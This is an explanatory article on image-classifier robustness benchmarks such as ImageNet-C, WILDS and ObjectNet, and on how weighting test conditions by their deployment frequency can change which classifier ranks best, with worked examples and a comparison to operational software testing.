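# Estimating how often distribution shifts occur in deployment to judge image classifier robustness

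## What robustness benchmarks measure and where frequency enters

A robustness benchmark is a set of test images for measuring how well an image classifier handles pictures unlike those it was trained on, such as blurred or noisy images or objects photographed from odd angles. Researchers usually average the results over many kinds of unusual picture and rank classifiers by that single score. The average normally gives each kind equal weight, even though some are very common in deployment and others are rare. Whether equal weighting is appropriate depends partly on whether researchers can estimate how often each kind occurs.

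### Classifiers, test sets and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "dragonfly". There is no obvious way to write rules by hand for recognising a cat (Johnson, 2019), so developers collect labelled images (the training set), use a learning algorithm to fit a model to them, and check the model on new labelled images (the test set). The standard collection is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Most papers report results on its 50,000 validation images.

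The reasoning behind a test score needs one assumption, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out. They posit a "true" distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that gives every possible image $x$, with its correct label $y$, some probability of turning up. What matters about a classifier $f$ is its error over that whole distribution:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

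Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, so researchers estimate the classifier's error rate from its share of mistakes on a test set. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the estimate, so sampling error is small. The larger risk is that the test images come from a different distribution than the images the classifier receives in deployment.

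The deployment distribution is the set of probabilities with which different images reach a classifier in use. Software engineers call an estimate of it an operational profile. A distribution shift occurs when the images a classifier later receives follow a different distribution from its training images. The Stanford AI Lab gives two examples: a diagnosis model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in others, and an animal recogniser used with new camera traps. A condition is any one kind of departure from ordinary images, such as fog, motion blur or an unusual viewpoint. A condition that degrades the image itself is a corruption.

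Whether a condition is a shift depends on the training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images scraped from the web, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise and blur that benchmarks add artificially. Such pictures are a shift for a classifier trained on ImageNet but ordinary training data for one trained on LAION.

### Two families of benchmark

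*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides the available tests into synthetic shifts, which modify existing images, and natural shifts, which use unmodified images.

The main synthetic benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 algorithms to each ImageNet validation image at five levels of severity, producing 75 altered versions of each. Three algorithms add noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four make "digital" changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The method takes little work, the original labels still apply, and the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

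Natural benchmarks lack that control but use real pictures, which their makers have chosen in very different ways. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could and collected 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, but their ranking hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so a small difference in the selection rule was enough to change every score.

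*ObjectNet*, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, contains 50,000 images with deliberately randomized backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. Performance on it drops by 40 to 45% relative to other benchmarks. The randomization is an experimental control, so the share of odd viewpoints in the set does not indicate how common they are in the photographs people take.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified. The researchers downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, removed those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and selected from the rest. For the dragonfly class, they started with 81,413 images. The filter left 8,925, a further step to vary the types of mistake left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of these by hand. Low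 accuracy on those 80 shows that such mistakes exist and that other networks share them, but it doesn't measure what percentage of a user's dragonfly photographs would be mislabelled.

ImageNet's annotators were instructed to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-R from the kinds of images this rule excluded. They gathered 30,000 renditions of 200 classes using search terms such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo".

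WILDS comes closest to deployment. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten datasets (some of them text or molecules) in which the shift is one that practitioners actually face: another hospital, another camera trap, later satellite images. They also give frequency a formal place. Each dataset consists of domains $d$, such as hospitals or regions, and each domain has its own distribution $P_d$. Training and test data are mixtures of those domains in different proportions $q_d$:

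$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

If each domain's share of the test set matched its share in deployment, the average test error would estimate the error in use. But when training and test data differ only in these proportions, Koh and colleagues typically score a model by its worst domain. One model had 55.3% accuracy on satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa, so its score was 32.8%. Scoring this way protects the smaller groups, and it means the score doesn't depend on the proportions.

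Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. Blur was an exception. The ImageNet-R team collected 1,000 photographs with real blur from Flickr and found that error on ImageNet-C's synthetic blur did track error on these photographs. This matters for weighting by frequency because a weight multiplies an error rate. If the error on artificial fog is a poor guide to the error on real fog, knowing exactly how often fog occurs will not correct the score.

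### A definition with frequencies and a score without them

Hendrycks and Dietterich did put frequency into their definition. They start from ordinary accuracy, the probability that $f(x) = y$ for an image from $\mathcal{D}$. Then they introduce a set $C$ of corruption functions, each of which turns a clean image $x$ into a corrupted one $c(x)$, and define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

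The outer symbol is an expectation, that is, an average in which each corruption counts in proportion to its probability $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$. Written out, it is

$$\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{P}_C(c)\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x)) = y)$$

and Hendrycks and Dietterich state that $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$ should "approximate the real-world frequency" of the corruption. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which is a classifier's accuracy under the most damaging small change an attacker could make. A worst case needs no probabilities. An average always has some, whether or not anybody has measured them.

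The score they built is the mean corruption error, or mCE. First they compute the classifier's error rate $E_{s,c}^f$ on each corruption $c$ at each severity $s$ from 1 to 5. They add up the five error rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a baseline:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c^f$$

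A lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and has an mCE of 76.7%. Its corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, and the mCE weights all 15 corruption types equally.

The definition includes the frequencies of corruptions, but the score leaves them out. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as "frequently encountered in natural images" but give no count for any of them. They explain how each arises. For example, Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens or window. These explanations don't establish how common each corruption is. The equal average then treats impulse noise and JPEG compression as equally likely, and the mildest fog as likely as the thickest.

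Nor are the weights quite equal once the division by AlexNet's errors comes in. Rearranging the formula shows that a point of raw error on corruption $c$ carries a weight of

$$w_c = \frac{1}{15\,\sum_{s} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

so mistakes cost most on the corruptions that AlexNet handled best. The purpose of the division is to make easy and hard corruptions comparable, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, including one with 100% error everywhere. Each baseline nevertheless implies its own set of weights, and none of them comes from the world outside the benchmark. Clean images get no weight in the mCE at all, however large their share in use.

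This doesn't invalidate the benchmark, which was also meant to test classifiers on corruptions absent from their training data, a purpose for which frequency matters less. But an mCE estimates the expectation in the definition only if the 15 corruptions happen to be equally common.

Later work has mostly kept the arrangement. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same mCE and adds curves of accuracy against severity, which show what the average over severities hides. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports mCE on ImageNet-C and on two newer sets with 10 and 12 further corruptions. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) restate the 2019 definition and describe a plain average over all corruptions as the straightforward way to measure corruption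 robustness, but concede that "we cannot be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world". They draw the cautious conclusion that a method that improves robustness should not reduce accuracy on clean images.

Li and colleagues chose the six distortions in LAION-C partly because such images are improbable even in web-scale collections. The distortions include mosaics of small pictures and checkerboards of light and dark. For this benchmark, being common in the real world was a reason to exclude a condition.

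### Corrupted images as the tail of an unchanged distribution

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, searched the literature from 2012 to mid-2021 and found no rigorous definition of robustness outside work on adversarial attacks. They propose a definition based on a causal diagram of how images are produced. In the diagram, a scene contains the objects to be recognised, other objects that distract or get in the way, and an environment with its weather and lighting. A sensor captures the scene, and a rendering step may then compress or restyle the image. Each variable has a probability distribution.

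In this framework a corrupted image is a rare draw from a distribution that has not changed. If $E_A$ stands for the appearance of the environment, a value $e_{\text{corrupt}}$ such as a freak weather event lies in the "tail" when

$$p(E_A = e_{\text{corrupt}}) < \delta$$

for some small threshold $\delta$. A distribution shift is something else: a real change in the distribution of one or more variables. Their example is a vehicle that reads street signs. Take it to a new country and the signs, the languages and the landscape all change, which is a shift. Snow in Egypt or Florida is a corruption, because it belongs to the weather there as a very unlikely value.

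To test robustness, Drenkow and colleagues would replace the real distribution of weather, for the test only, with an artificial one that favours snow, then measure accuracy on all the street signs under it. Under Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 definition, a rare corruption should count for little in the average, whereas Drenkow and colleagues treat a condition as a matter of robustness because it is rare, and their test deliberately makes it more common than it really is. Where a condition is already common, like snow in a northern winter, it falls under ordinary accuracy.

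One has to know the distribution at least roughly to say where its tail begins, and the review gives no value for $\delta$. The line between tail and shift also depends on which distribution is assumed. If that distribution gives snow a tiny probability, a snowy test set samples the tail, but if it gives snow zero probability, the same test set is a distribution shift. Koh and colleagues encountered this problem in practice in WILDS, where a test domain may appear in the training data at very low frequency and fit neither of their two categories cleanly.

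In *RobustCLEVR*, a follow-up, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) also object that corruption benchmarks treat all severities as equally likely and corruptions as independent. Real severity varies continuously and often unevenly, and corruptions can share a cause. In dim light, for example, a camera uses a longer exposure or a more sensitive sensor setting, which brings motion blur or noise. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) likewise criticizes tests that apply blur, contrast and noise separately. ImageNet-C has some overlap between corruptions, since all its images, including the noisy ones, are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs.

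### Two meanings of "how often"

The question "how often does this happen?" can refer to two different quantities. Robustness researchers easily conflate them because they use "distribution shift" for both fog in a picture and a change of hospital.

One quantity is prevalence, the share of deployed images that show a given condition. If $Q$ is the deployment distribution, the prevalence of condition $k$ is

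$$\pi_k = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim Q}\,(x \text{ shows } k)$$

A benchmark uses frequency weights if it sets each condition's weight equal to its prevalence. Measuring prevalence requires a test that a person or program can apply to an image ("is it blurred?"), and the images that pass form a slice. Conditions such as dim light and noise can overlap, so prevalences need not add up to one, whereas the probabilities $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$ in the 2019 definition must. Replacing those probabilities with prevalences requires deciding how to treat an image that is both dark and noisy, for example by counting the combination as its own condition. A benchmark can also weight individual images instead of conditions. An image's importance weight is the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in the test set.

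The other quantity is how often the deployment distribution itself changes. Such a change over time within one system is called drift. Suppose two security cameras take the same number of pictures every day, and 5% of each camera's pictures for the year are blurred. The first camera's blurred pictures are scattered evenly through the year. The second camera's all come from the 18 days between someone knocking the lens out of focus and a technician fixing it. The prevalence of blur is the same for both cameras, and so is any score whose frequency weights are based on the year's totals. But the distribution changed twice at the second camera and never at the first.

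Whether something counts as a shift also depends on the reference period. A snowy week in January is a shift from the previous July but falls within the normal range of weather for a whole year. A single random sample of deployed images is enough to estimate prevalence over the period it covers. Counting changes requires dated images from a longer period and a rule for how large a difference counts as a change.

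## How the weights change which classifier looks best

Suppose someone knew the prevalence of every condition in the images that a classifier will receive. Let $p$ be the share of images that show any condition at all, and let $q_c$ be the share of those affected images that show condition $c$, so that the $q_c$ add up to one. Write $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ for the error of classifier $f$ on ordinary images and $E^f_c$ for its error on images with condition $c$. Its expected error in deployment is then

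$$L(f) = (1-p)\,E^f_{\text{clean}} + p\sum_c q_c\,E^f_c$$

If each combination of conditions counts as a separate condition, the prevalence of $c$ is $\pi_c = p\,q_c$. Severity also matters, because $E^f_c$ averages over mild and severe cases and so depends on how common each is.

To compare two classifiers, subtract one formula from the other. If classifier A is better by $a$ points on clean images and classifier B is better by $b$ points on the weighted average of affected images, A has the lower total error as long as $p$ stays below

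$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Above that share, B ranks higher. The value of $b$ depends on the $q_c$, so the ranking can change with how many images are affected and with what affects them, both of which are unknown.

### The weights already inside the mCE

The mCE leaves out clean images, which amounts to setting $p = 1$. The benchmark's design fixes the weights among corrupted images in three ways.

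Dividing by AlexNet's errors is one reason the weights are unequal. Hendrycks and Dietterich list these errors in an appendix, and they range from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise. A percentage point of raw error on brightness therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. If the weights on raw error are rescaled to add up to 100%, brightness gets 9.1% and impulse noise 5.6%, whereas equal weights would be 6.7% each.

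A category's weight also depends on how many corruptions it contains. There are three kinds of noise but four each of blur, weather and digital corruption, so noise would have 20% of the total weight and the others about 27% each. Dividing by AlexNet's errors lowers noise to 17% and raises the digital group to 30%. Adding a fourth kind of noise or merging two of the blurs would have changed these shares without any new information about how often the corruptions occur in deployment.

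Finally, each of the five severities has a weight of one fifth. Hendrycks and Dietterich say the severities range from "negligible to pulverizing". Most collections of photographs probably contain far more negligible corruptions than pulverizing ones, but confirming this would require counting them.

### A worked example: VGG-19 and ResNet-18

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, clean error and mCE rank two standard networks of the mid-2010s in opposite orders. VGG-19 misclassifies 27.6% of clean images and has an mCE of 88.9%, while ResNet-18 misclassifies 30.2% but has a better mCE of 84.7%.

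The mixture formula uses raw error rates, but the published corruption errors are ratios to AlexNet's. Multiplying each ratio by AlexNet's error recovers the raw figure. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives AlexNet's errors to six decimals. The table shows the results in per cent. A positive number in the last column means ResNet-18 makes fewer mistakes.

| Images | AlexNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 minus ResNet-18 |
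|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5 | 27.6 | 30.2 | −2.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 1.8 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 2.7 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 3.7 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 4.1 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6 | 81.0 | 75.2 | 5.8 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 0.8 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 2.6 |
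| Frost | 82.7 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 1.7 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 61.4 | 63.9 | −2.5 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 38.4 | 39.0 | −0.6 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 1.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 62.7 | 58.1 | 4.5 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 15.8 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 5.5 |
| Mean of the 15 corruptions | 78.9 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 3.3 |

VGG-19 is ahead on clean images, fog and brightness, and behind on the other 13 corruptions. With equal weights on the corruptions, $a = 2.6$ and $b = 3.3$, and the ranking flips at

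$$p^* = \frac{2.6}{2.6 + 3.33} \approx 0.44$$

The published ratios are whole numbers, so the result has some rounding error. The ImageNet-C paper also has a table of ratios computed after subtracting clean error, and the same calculation from that table gives 45%. Either way, ResNet-18 is the better choice only if nearly half of all deployed images are corrupted as severely as those in the benchmark. If 10% are, VGG-19 has a total error of 31.9%, against 33.9% for ResNet-18, even though its mCE is worse.

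Pixelation alone accounts for a third of ResNet-18's lead on the mCE. VGG-19 is worse than AlexNet on pixelated images, which arise when software enlarges a low-resolution picture. Without this corruption, the mCE gap shrinks to about three points and the flip point moves to 52%. The next table shows how the flip point changes with the mix of corruptions, with equal weights inside each mix.

| What the affected images show | ResNet-18's lead on them (points) | Share of affected images above which ResNet-18 wins |
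|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 3.3 | 44% |
| All except pixelation | 2.4 | 52% |
| The three noises | 2.7 | 49% |
| The four blurs | 3.3 | 44% |
| The four digital corruptions | 6.9 | 27% |
| Pixelation only | 15.8 | 14% |
| Fog and brightness only | −1.5 | never |

For the four weather corruptions together, the lead is only about 0.3 points, and the figures are rounded too coarsely to confirm it. ResNet-18 is the better choice for an app that receives many enlarged thumbnails, even if six images in seven are clean. For a camera that meets only fog and changing daylight, VGG-19 is always the better choice.

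This pair is not typical, though. The same paper lists seven networks, which make 21 pairs. In 16 of those pairs, one network is at least as good as the other, after rounding to the nearest point, on clean images and on all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, for example, beats both VGG-19 and ResNet-18 on all of these. As long as the severities stay equally weighted, no choice of $p$ or $q_c$ can reverse the ranking of such a pair. Weights matter when two classifiers have different strengths, which is more likely for close competitors than for an old network and a much better new one.

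### How much harm wrong weights can do

Real weights will be estimates, so it helps to know how accurate they must be. Treat clean images as one more condition. Let $w_i$ be the weights used for scoring and $w_i'$ the true ones, each set adding up to one. The total variation distance between them is

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i - w_i'|$$

which is the amount of weight one would have to move to turn one set into the other. If the estimate puts 30% on fog where the truth is 20%, and takes the difference from snow, $\delta$ is 0.1.

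With errors $e_i$, the resulting score is wrong by $\sum_i (w_i - w_i')\,e_i$. Some conditions have too much weight. Their excesses add up to $\delta$, and each multiplies an error no larger than the biggest, $e_{\max}$. The rest have too little weight. Their shortfalls must also add up to $\delta$, because both sets sum to one, and each multiplies an error no smaller than $e_{\min}$. So

$$\left|\sum_i (w_i - w_i')\,e_i\right| \le \delta\,(e_{\max} - e_{\min})$$

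Errors in the weights do little harm if they are small, or if the classifier does about equally well under every shift. For example, dividing by AlexNet's errors moves only 6% of the weight away from equal weighting. ResNet-18's errors span 45 points across the corruptions, so its average can shift by at most 2.8 points, and it shifts by 1.6. VGG-19's average shifts by nearly the same amount, so the gap between the two networks hardly changes.

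For a ranking, we bound the gap between two classifiers' average errors by replacing $e_i$ with $d_i$, the difference between their errors on condition $i$. The order cannot change if the measured gap exceeds $\delta\,(d_{\max} - d_{\min})$. Among the 15 corruptions, VGG-19's error minus ResNet-18's ranges from −2.5 points on fog to 15.8 on pixelation, a range of 18.3 points. The average gap is 3.3 points, so the order holds as long as less than 18% of the weight is misplaced. This guarantee is cautious because it assumes that all the misplaced weight moves from pixelation to fog, but pixelation has only a fifteenth of the weight. If weight moves to fog from each corruption in turn, starting with the one most favourable to ResNet-18, about 35% must move to close the gap.

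Leaving out clean images is a far larger error than any of these. If 10% of deployed images are corrupted, a score computed only on corrupted images misallocates at least 90% of its weight, and under the bound, the gap between the two networks could be off by more than 16 points. In this example, a rough estimate of $p$ is therefore more useful than an exact count of how the corrupted images divide into noise and blur.

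### The choice of conditions as a weight

A condition that a benchmark omits has a weight of zero, and one that it includes in several similar versions counts several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this second effect. They train one network with corruption $c_1$ added to its training images, another with $c_2$, and a third with neither. For each network $m$ they compute robustness $R^m_c$, which is its accuracy on images with corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlapping score then compares what a network gains from training on the other corruption with what it gains from training on the corruption itself:

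$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

A score of 1 means the two corruptions are interchangeable for this purpose, and a score of 0 means training on one doesn't help with the other. In ImageNet-C, the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation overlap most. A method that helps with one of them tends to help with the rest, so the benchmark counts its benefit eight times.

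Laugros and colleagues checked this on four published methods for making ResNet-50 more robust. All four reduced the average corruption error much more on the eight overlapping corruptions than on the other seven. For two of the methods, the ranking depends on how much weight the overlapping group gets. ANT, which adds learned noise to the training images, scores 60 on the overlapping group and 68 on the others (lower is better). AugMix, which blends several simple alterations of each image, scores 66 and 65. ANT therefore ranks higher if the overlapping group has more than a third of the weight, and AugMix does otherwise. In ImageNet-C the group has 8/15 of the weight, or 53%, so ANT ranks higher there.

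Omitting a corruption from a benchmark can also affect which classifier looks best. Three of the four methods, including ANT, did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both of the tested corruptions that overlap with nothing in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edges of the picture, and the other covers a random square of it. It is not unusual for a lens to be obstructed or for a finger to cover part of the frame.

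In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie traced such results to visual similarity. Training a network on shifted, sheared or rotated images reduced its error on motion blur, although the training images contained no motion blur, because overlaid shifted copies of an image look much like a blurred picture. Training on altered colours brought no such gain. When the researchers replaced the benchmark's corruptions with new ones chosen to look different, methods designed for robustness lost much of their advantage, some more than others. A method can thus score well on the 15 corruptions because its training images resemble them, and reweighting those 15 by frequency would not reveal this.

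*BenchScope* (2026) tested how much the ranking of 4,576 language models on a leaderboard depends on the weights given to its six benchmarks. When the weights were drawn at random, with every combination equally likely, the first-placed model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models reached the top. With weights closer to equal, it still changed in 19%. Dropping one redundant benchmark moved the leader to fourth, though the ranking as a whole barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.946, where 1 means an identical order). The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. The size of these effects may differ for image classifiers, but the pattern fits the seven networks above, where most pairs keep their order when the weights change and only close pairs can swap.

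A benchmark can also choose weights to make its rankings consistent. *LR0.FM* (2025), which tests image classifiers on low-resolution pictures, uses a program to search for the dataset weights that make the combined ranking agree best with the rankings on individual datasets. *LR0.FM* acknowledges that some datasets may end up with minimal weight, and recommends the result for comparing models rather than for measuring their true robustness. Agreement between datasets doesn't indicate which pictures users send.

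### Whether tested conditions stand in for real ones

All the calculations so far use values of $E_c$ measured on artificially corrupted images. Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, tested how well such errors predict behaviour on real photographs. Their results differ, partly because they measure robustness differently.

Taori and colleagues, who found little transfer from synthetic to natural shifts, first removed the influence of ordinary accuracy. Better models do better on nearly every test set, so a raw comparison mostly rediscovers which models are better. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 standard models, predicting accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the usual ones, and defined effective robustness as what a model achieves beyond that prediction:

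$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{usual}}(f))$$

They computed this for the average over image corruptions and again for ImageNetV2, the repeated collection of ImageNet photographs. Among nonstandard models, the correlation between the two was only 0.24. Brightness and Gaussian blur tracked the natural dataset shifts better than most corruptions did, but training on either did not give models substantial effective robustness on those shifts. Their conclusion concerned the equally weighted average over many corruptions, and they left open whether particular corruptions might predict particular natural shifts. If someone could establish which ones do, that would be a reason to weight corruptions unequally.

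In a second paper from 2021, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici tested the effect of changing the selection of corruptions. They used overlapping scores to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, five of which correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour. They then assembled thousands of benchmarks at random and, for 21 models, correlated the accuracy loss on each benchmark with the loss on five natural test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

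For benchmarks of six corruptions, the mean correlation rose from 0.67 with two categories to 0.72 with all six. Tripling the number of corruptions, with the six categories still balanced, raised it to 0.75. For benchmarks of 12 corruptions from the same categories, it fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as Laugros and colleagues made the number per category more unequal. ImageNet-C averaged no better than about 0.70, but it clearly beat the balanced benchmarks on ImageNetV2, a result the researchers could not explain.

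These correlations look much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but they are based on plain losses of accuracy, without subtracting what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. They are also averages over few models, and the differences between them are modest. The experiment supports the claim that an even spread over distinct kinds of damage predicts performance on a varied set of natural shifts somewhat better than a lopsided one. It doesn't show that an even spread suits a particular deployment, because researchers designed the five natural test sets, and none of them is a sample of the images a given camera takes.

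Later evidence from a related task suggests a risk in concentrating the weight. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared performance under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at middle severity, with performance on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Averaged over all corruptions and conditions, the two correlated at 0.76. The correlation between artificial and real snow was 0.87, but it was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did.

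A few poor imitations of real conditions can have little effect on an average over many corruptions. If the frequency weights put most of the mass on fog, the score would depend mostly on how well fog is imitated. VGG-19's advantage in the example above depends on fog and brightness, the two corruptions whose imitations did worst here. These results are for pixel labelling rather than classification, so the numbers may not carry over, but anyone who weights a single condition heavily has reason to test on real photographs of it.

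### Rankings that change with severity

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found in *CNS-Bench* that the better classifier at one severity is often not better at all of them, so ImageNet-C's equal weighting of five severities can favor the wrong classifier. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, and trained small add-on modules that gradually increase one shift at a time while keeping the object roughly the same. The benchmark has about 192,000 images and covers 14 shifts, six of them weather or airborne dust and eight of them styles such as cartoon or graffiti. They tested more than 40 classifiers on it.

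For the cartoon style, the compared network designs ranked in the same order at every strength. For the painting style, a vision transformer (ViT) did better than the others when the shift was weak and worse when it was strong. The researchers counted two models as tied when the uncertainty ranges of their accuracies overlapped, so the reversals are not just noise. They also found reversals with ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, tested at seven strengths.

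The way failures accumulate as a shift grows also depends on the type of shift. Dünkel and colleagues record each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulate gradually under snow, but under the cartoon style many occur at a strength of about 1.5 on a scale that runs to 2.5. For a condition like the cartoon style, a classifier's accuracy in deployment depends heavily on whether images usually fall just below or just above that strength, which we can't infer from the condition's prevalence alone.

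In the benchmark's full results, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, classifies 93% of the unaltered generated images correctly, against 87% for a version of CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. Averaged over all 14 shifts, ConvNeXt-B still leads by 89% to 87% at strength 1.5, but CLIP leads by a point at strength 2 and by 81% to 79% at 2.5. An equal average over the strengths favours ConvNeXt-B. By a calculation like the earlier one, CLIP would do better in a deployment with only the heaviest shifts if they affected more than about three quarters of the images, because it trails by six points on unaltered images and leads by two at strength 2.5. CLIP may also have an advantage on this benchmark, because it was used in the filter that removed generated pictures no longer showing the right object.

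## Whether frequency should set the weights

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking, and real frequencies are the obvious candidate. The first argument for them is that people deciding whether to use a classifier need to know how well it will work in their own setting. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that is about to adopt a neural network for sorting MRI scans into benign and malignant. A foreign company trained the network on its own data, so the hospital needs to know how well the network performs with local patients and scanners. An average over 15 equally weighted kinds of image damage would not measure that.

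A frequency-weighted score estimates the expected error in use. If the score is 3% and a hospital classifies 20,000 scans a year, it should expect about 600 wrong answers. The hospital or a regulator can check that prediction a year later. They could check a score that weights all conditions equally this way only if the conditions occurred equally often.

The other argument is about cost. The hospital may need a biopsy to label a single scan, and money spent on labelling examples of rare conditions cannot be spent on common ones.

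Li, Ma and colleagues go further and say that testing is meaningless if it ignores the context of use. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible contexts. Their claim is too strong, because that average includes contexts no user will ever meet. Some classifiers also outperform others whatever the mix of corruptions, as ResNet-50 does VGG-19.

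### Debug testing and operational testing

Engineers had the same argument about testing ordinary software decades ago. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two approaches. In debug testing, the tester looks for inputs likely to make the program fail, such as extreme values. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, so the faults that users would meet most often tend to appear first.

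Faults differ in how often they cause failures. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) cites a 1984 analysis of field data in which about 30% of the faults would each have shown up less than once in 5,000 years of use. Users would notice almost no difference if a tester fixed all of those faults.

Frankl and colleagues express the comparison in a formula. Suppose a program has one fault, which causes a failure on a share $q$ of the inputs in the operational profile. A debug tester chooses inputs differently and hits the fault with probability $d$ on each test. If the tester repairs the fault as soon as it appears, the expected failure rate after $T$ tests is

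$$q(1-d)^T \ \text{ for debug testing}, \qquad q(1-q)^T \ \text{ for operational testing.}$$

Debug testing is better whenever $d > q$, that is, whenever the tester's hunches beat chance encounters in ordinary use.

With several faults, even good hunches may not be enough. One of their examples is a program with six faults. The largest causes a failure on 1% of uses and the other five on 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. The tester can run six tests and wants to cut the total to 1%, which requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones. A debug tester aims one test at each fault. The test aimed at the large fault finds it only 1% of the time, and the table covers a range of success rates for the small ones.

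| Method | Chance of finding at least one fault | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 9% | 6% |
| Debug testing, 100% success on small faults | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% success on small faults | 99.8% | 18% |
| Debug testing, 50% success on small faults | 97% | 4% |

At a 50% success rate, the debug tester nearly always finds a fault but reaches the target less often than the operational tester, who usually finds none. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that the number of faults found is a poor guide to how reliable the program has become.

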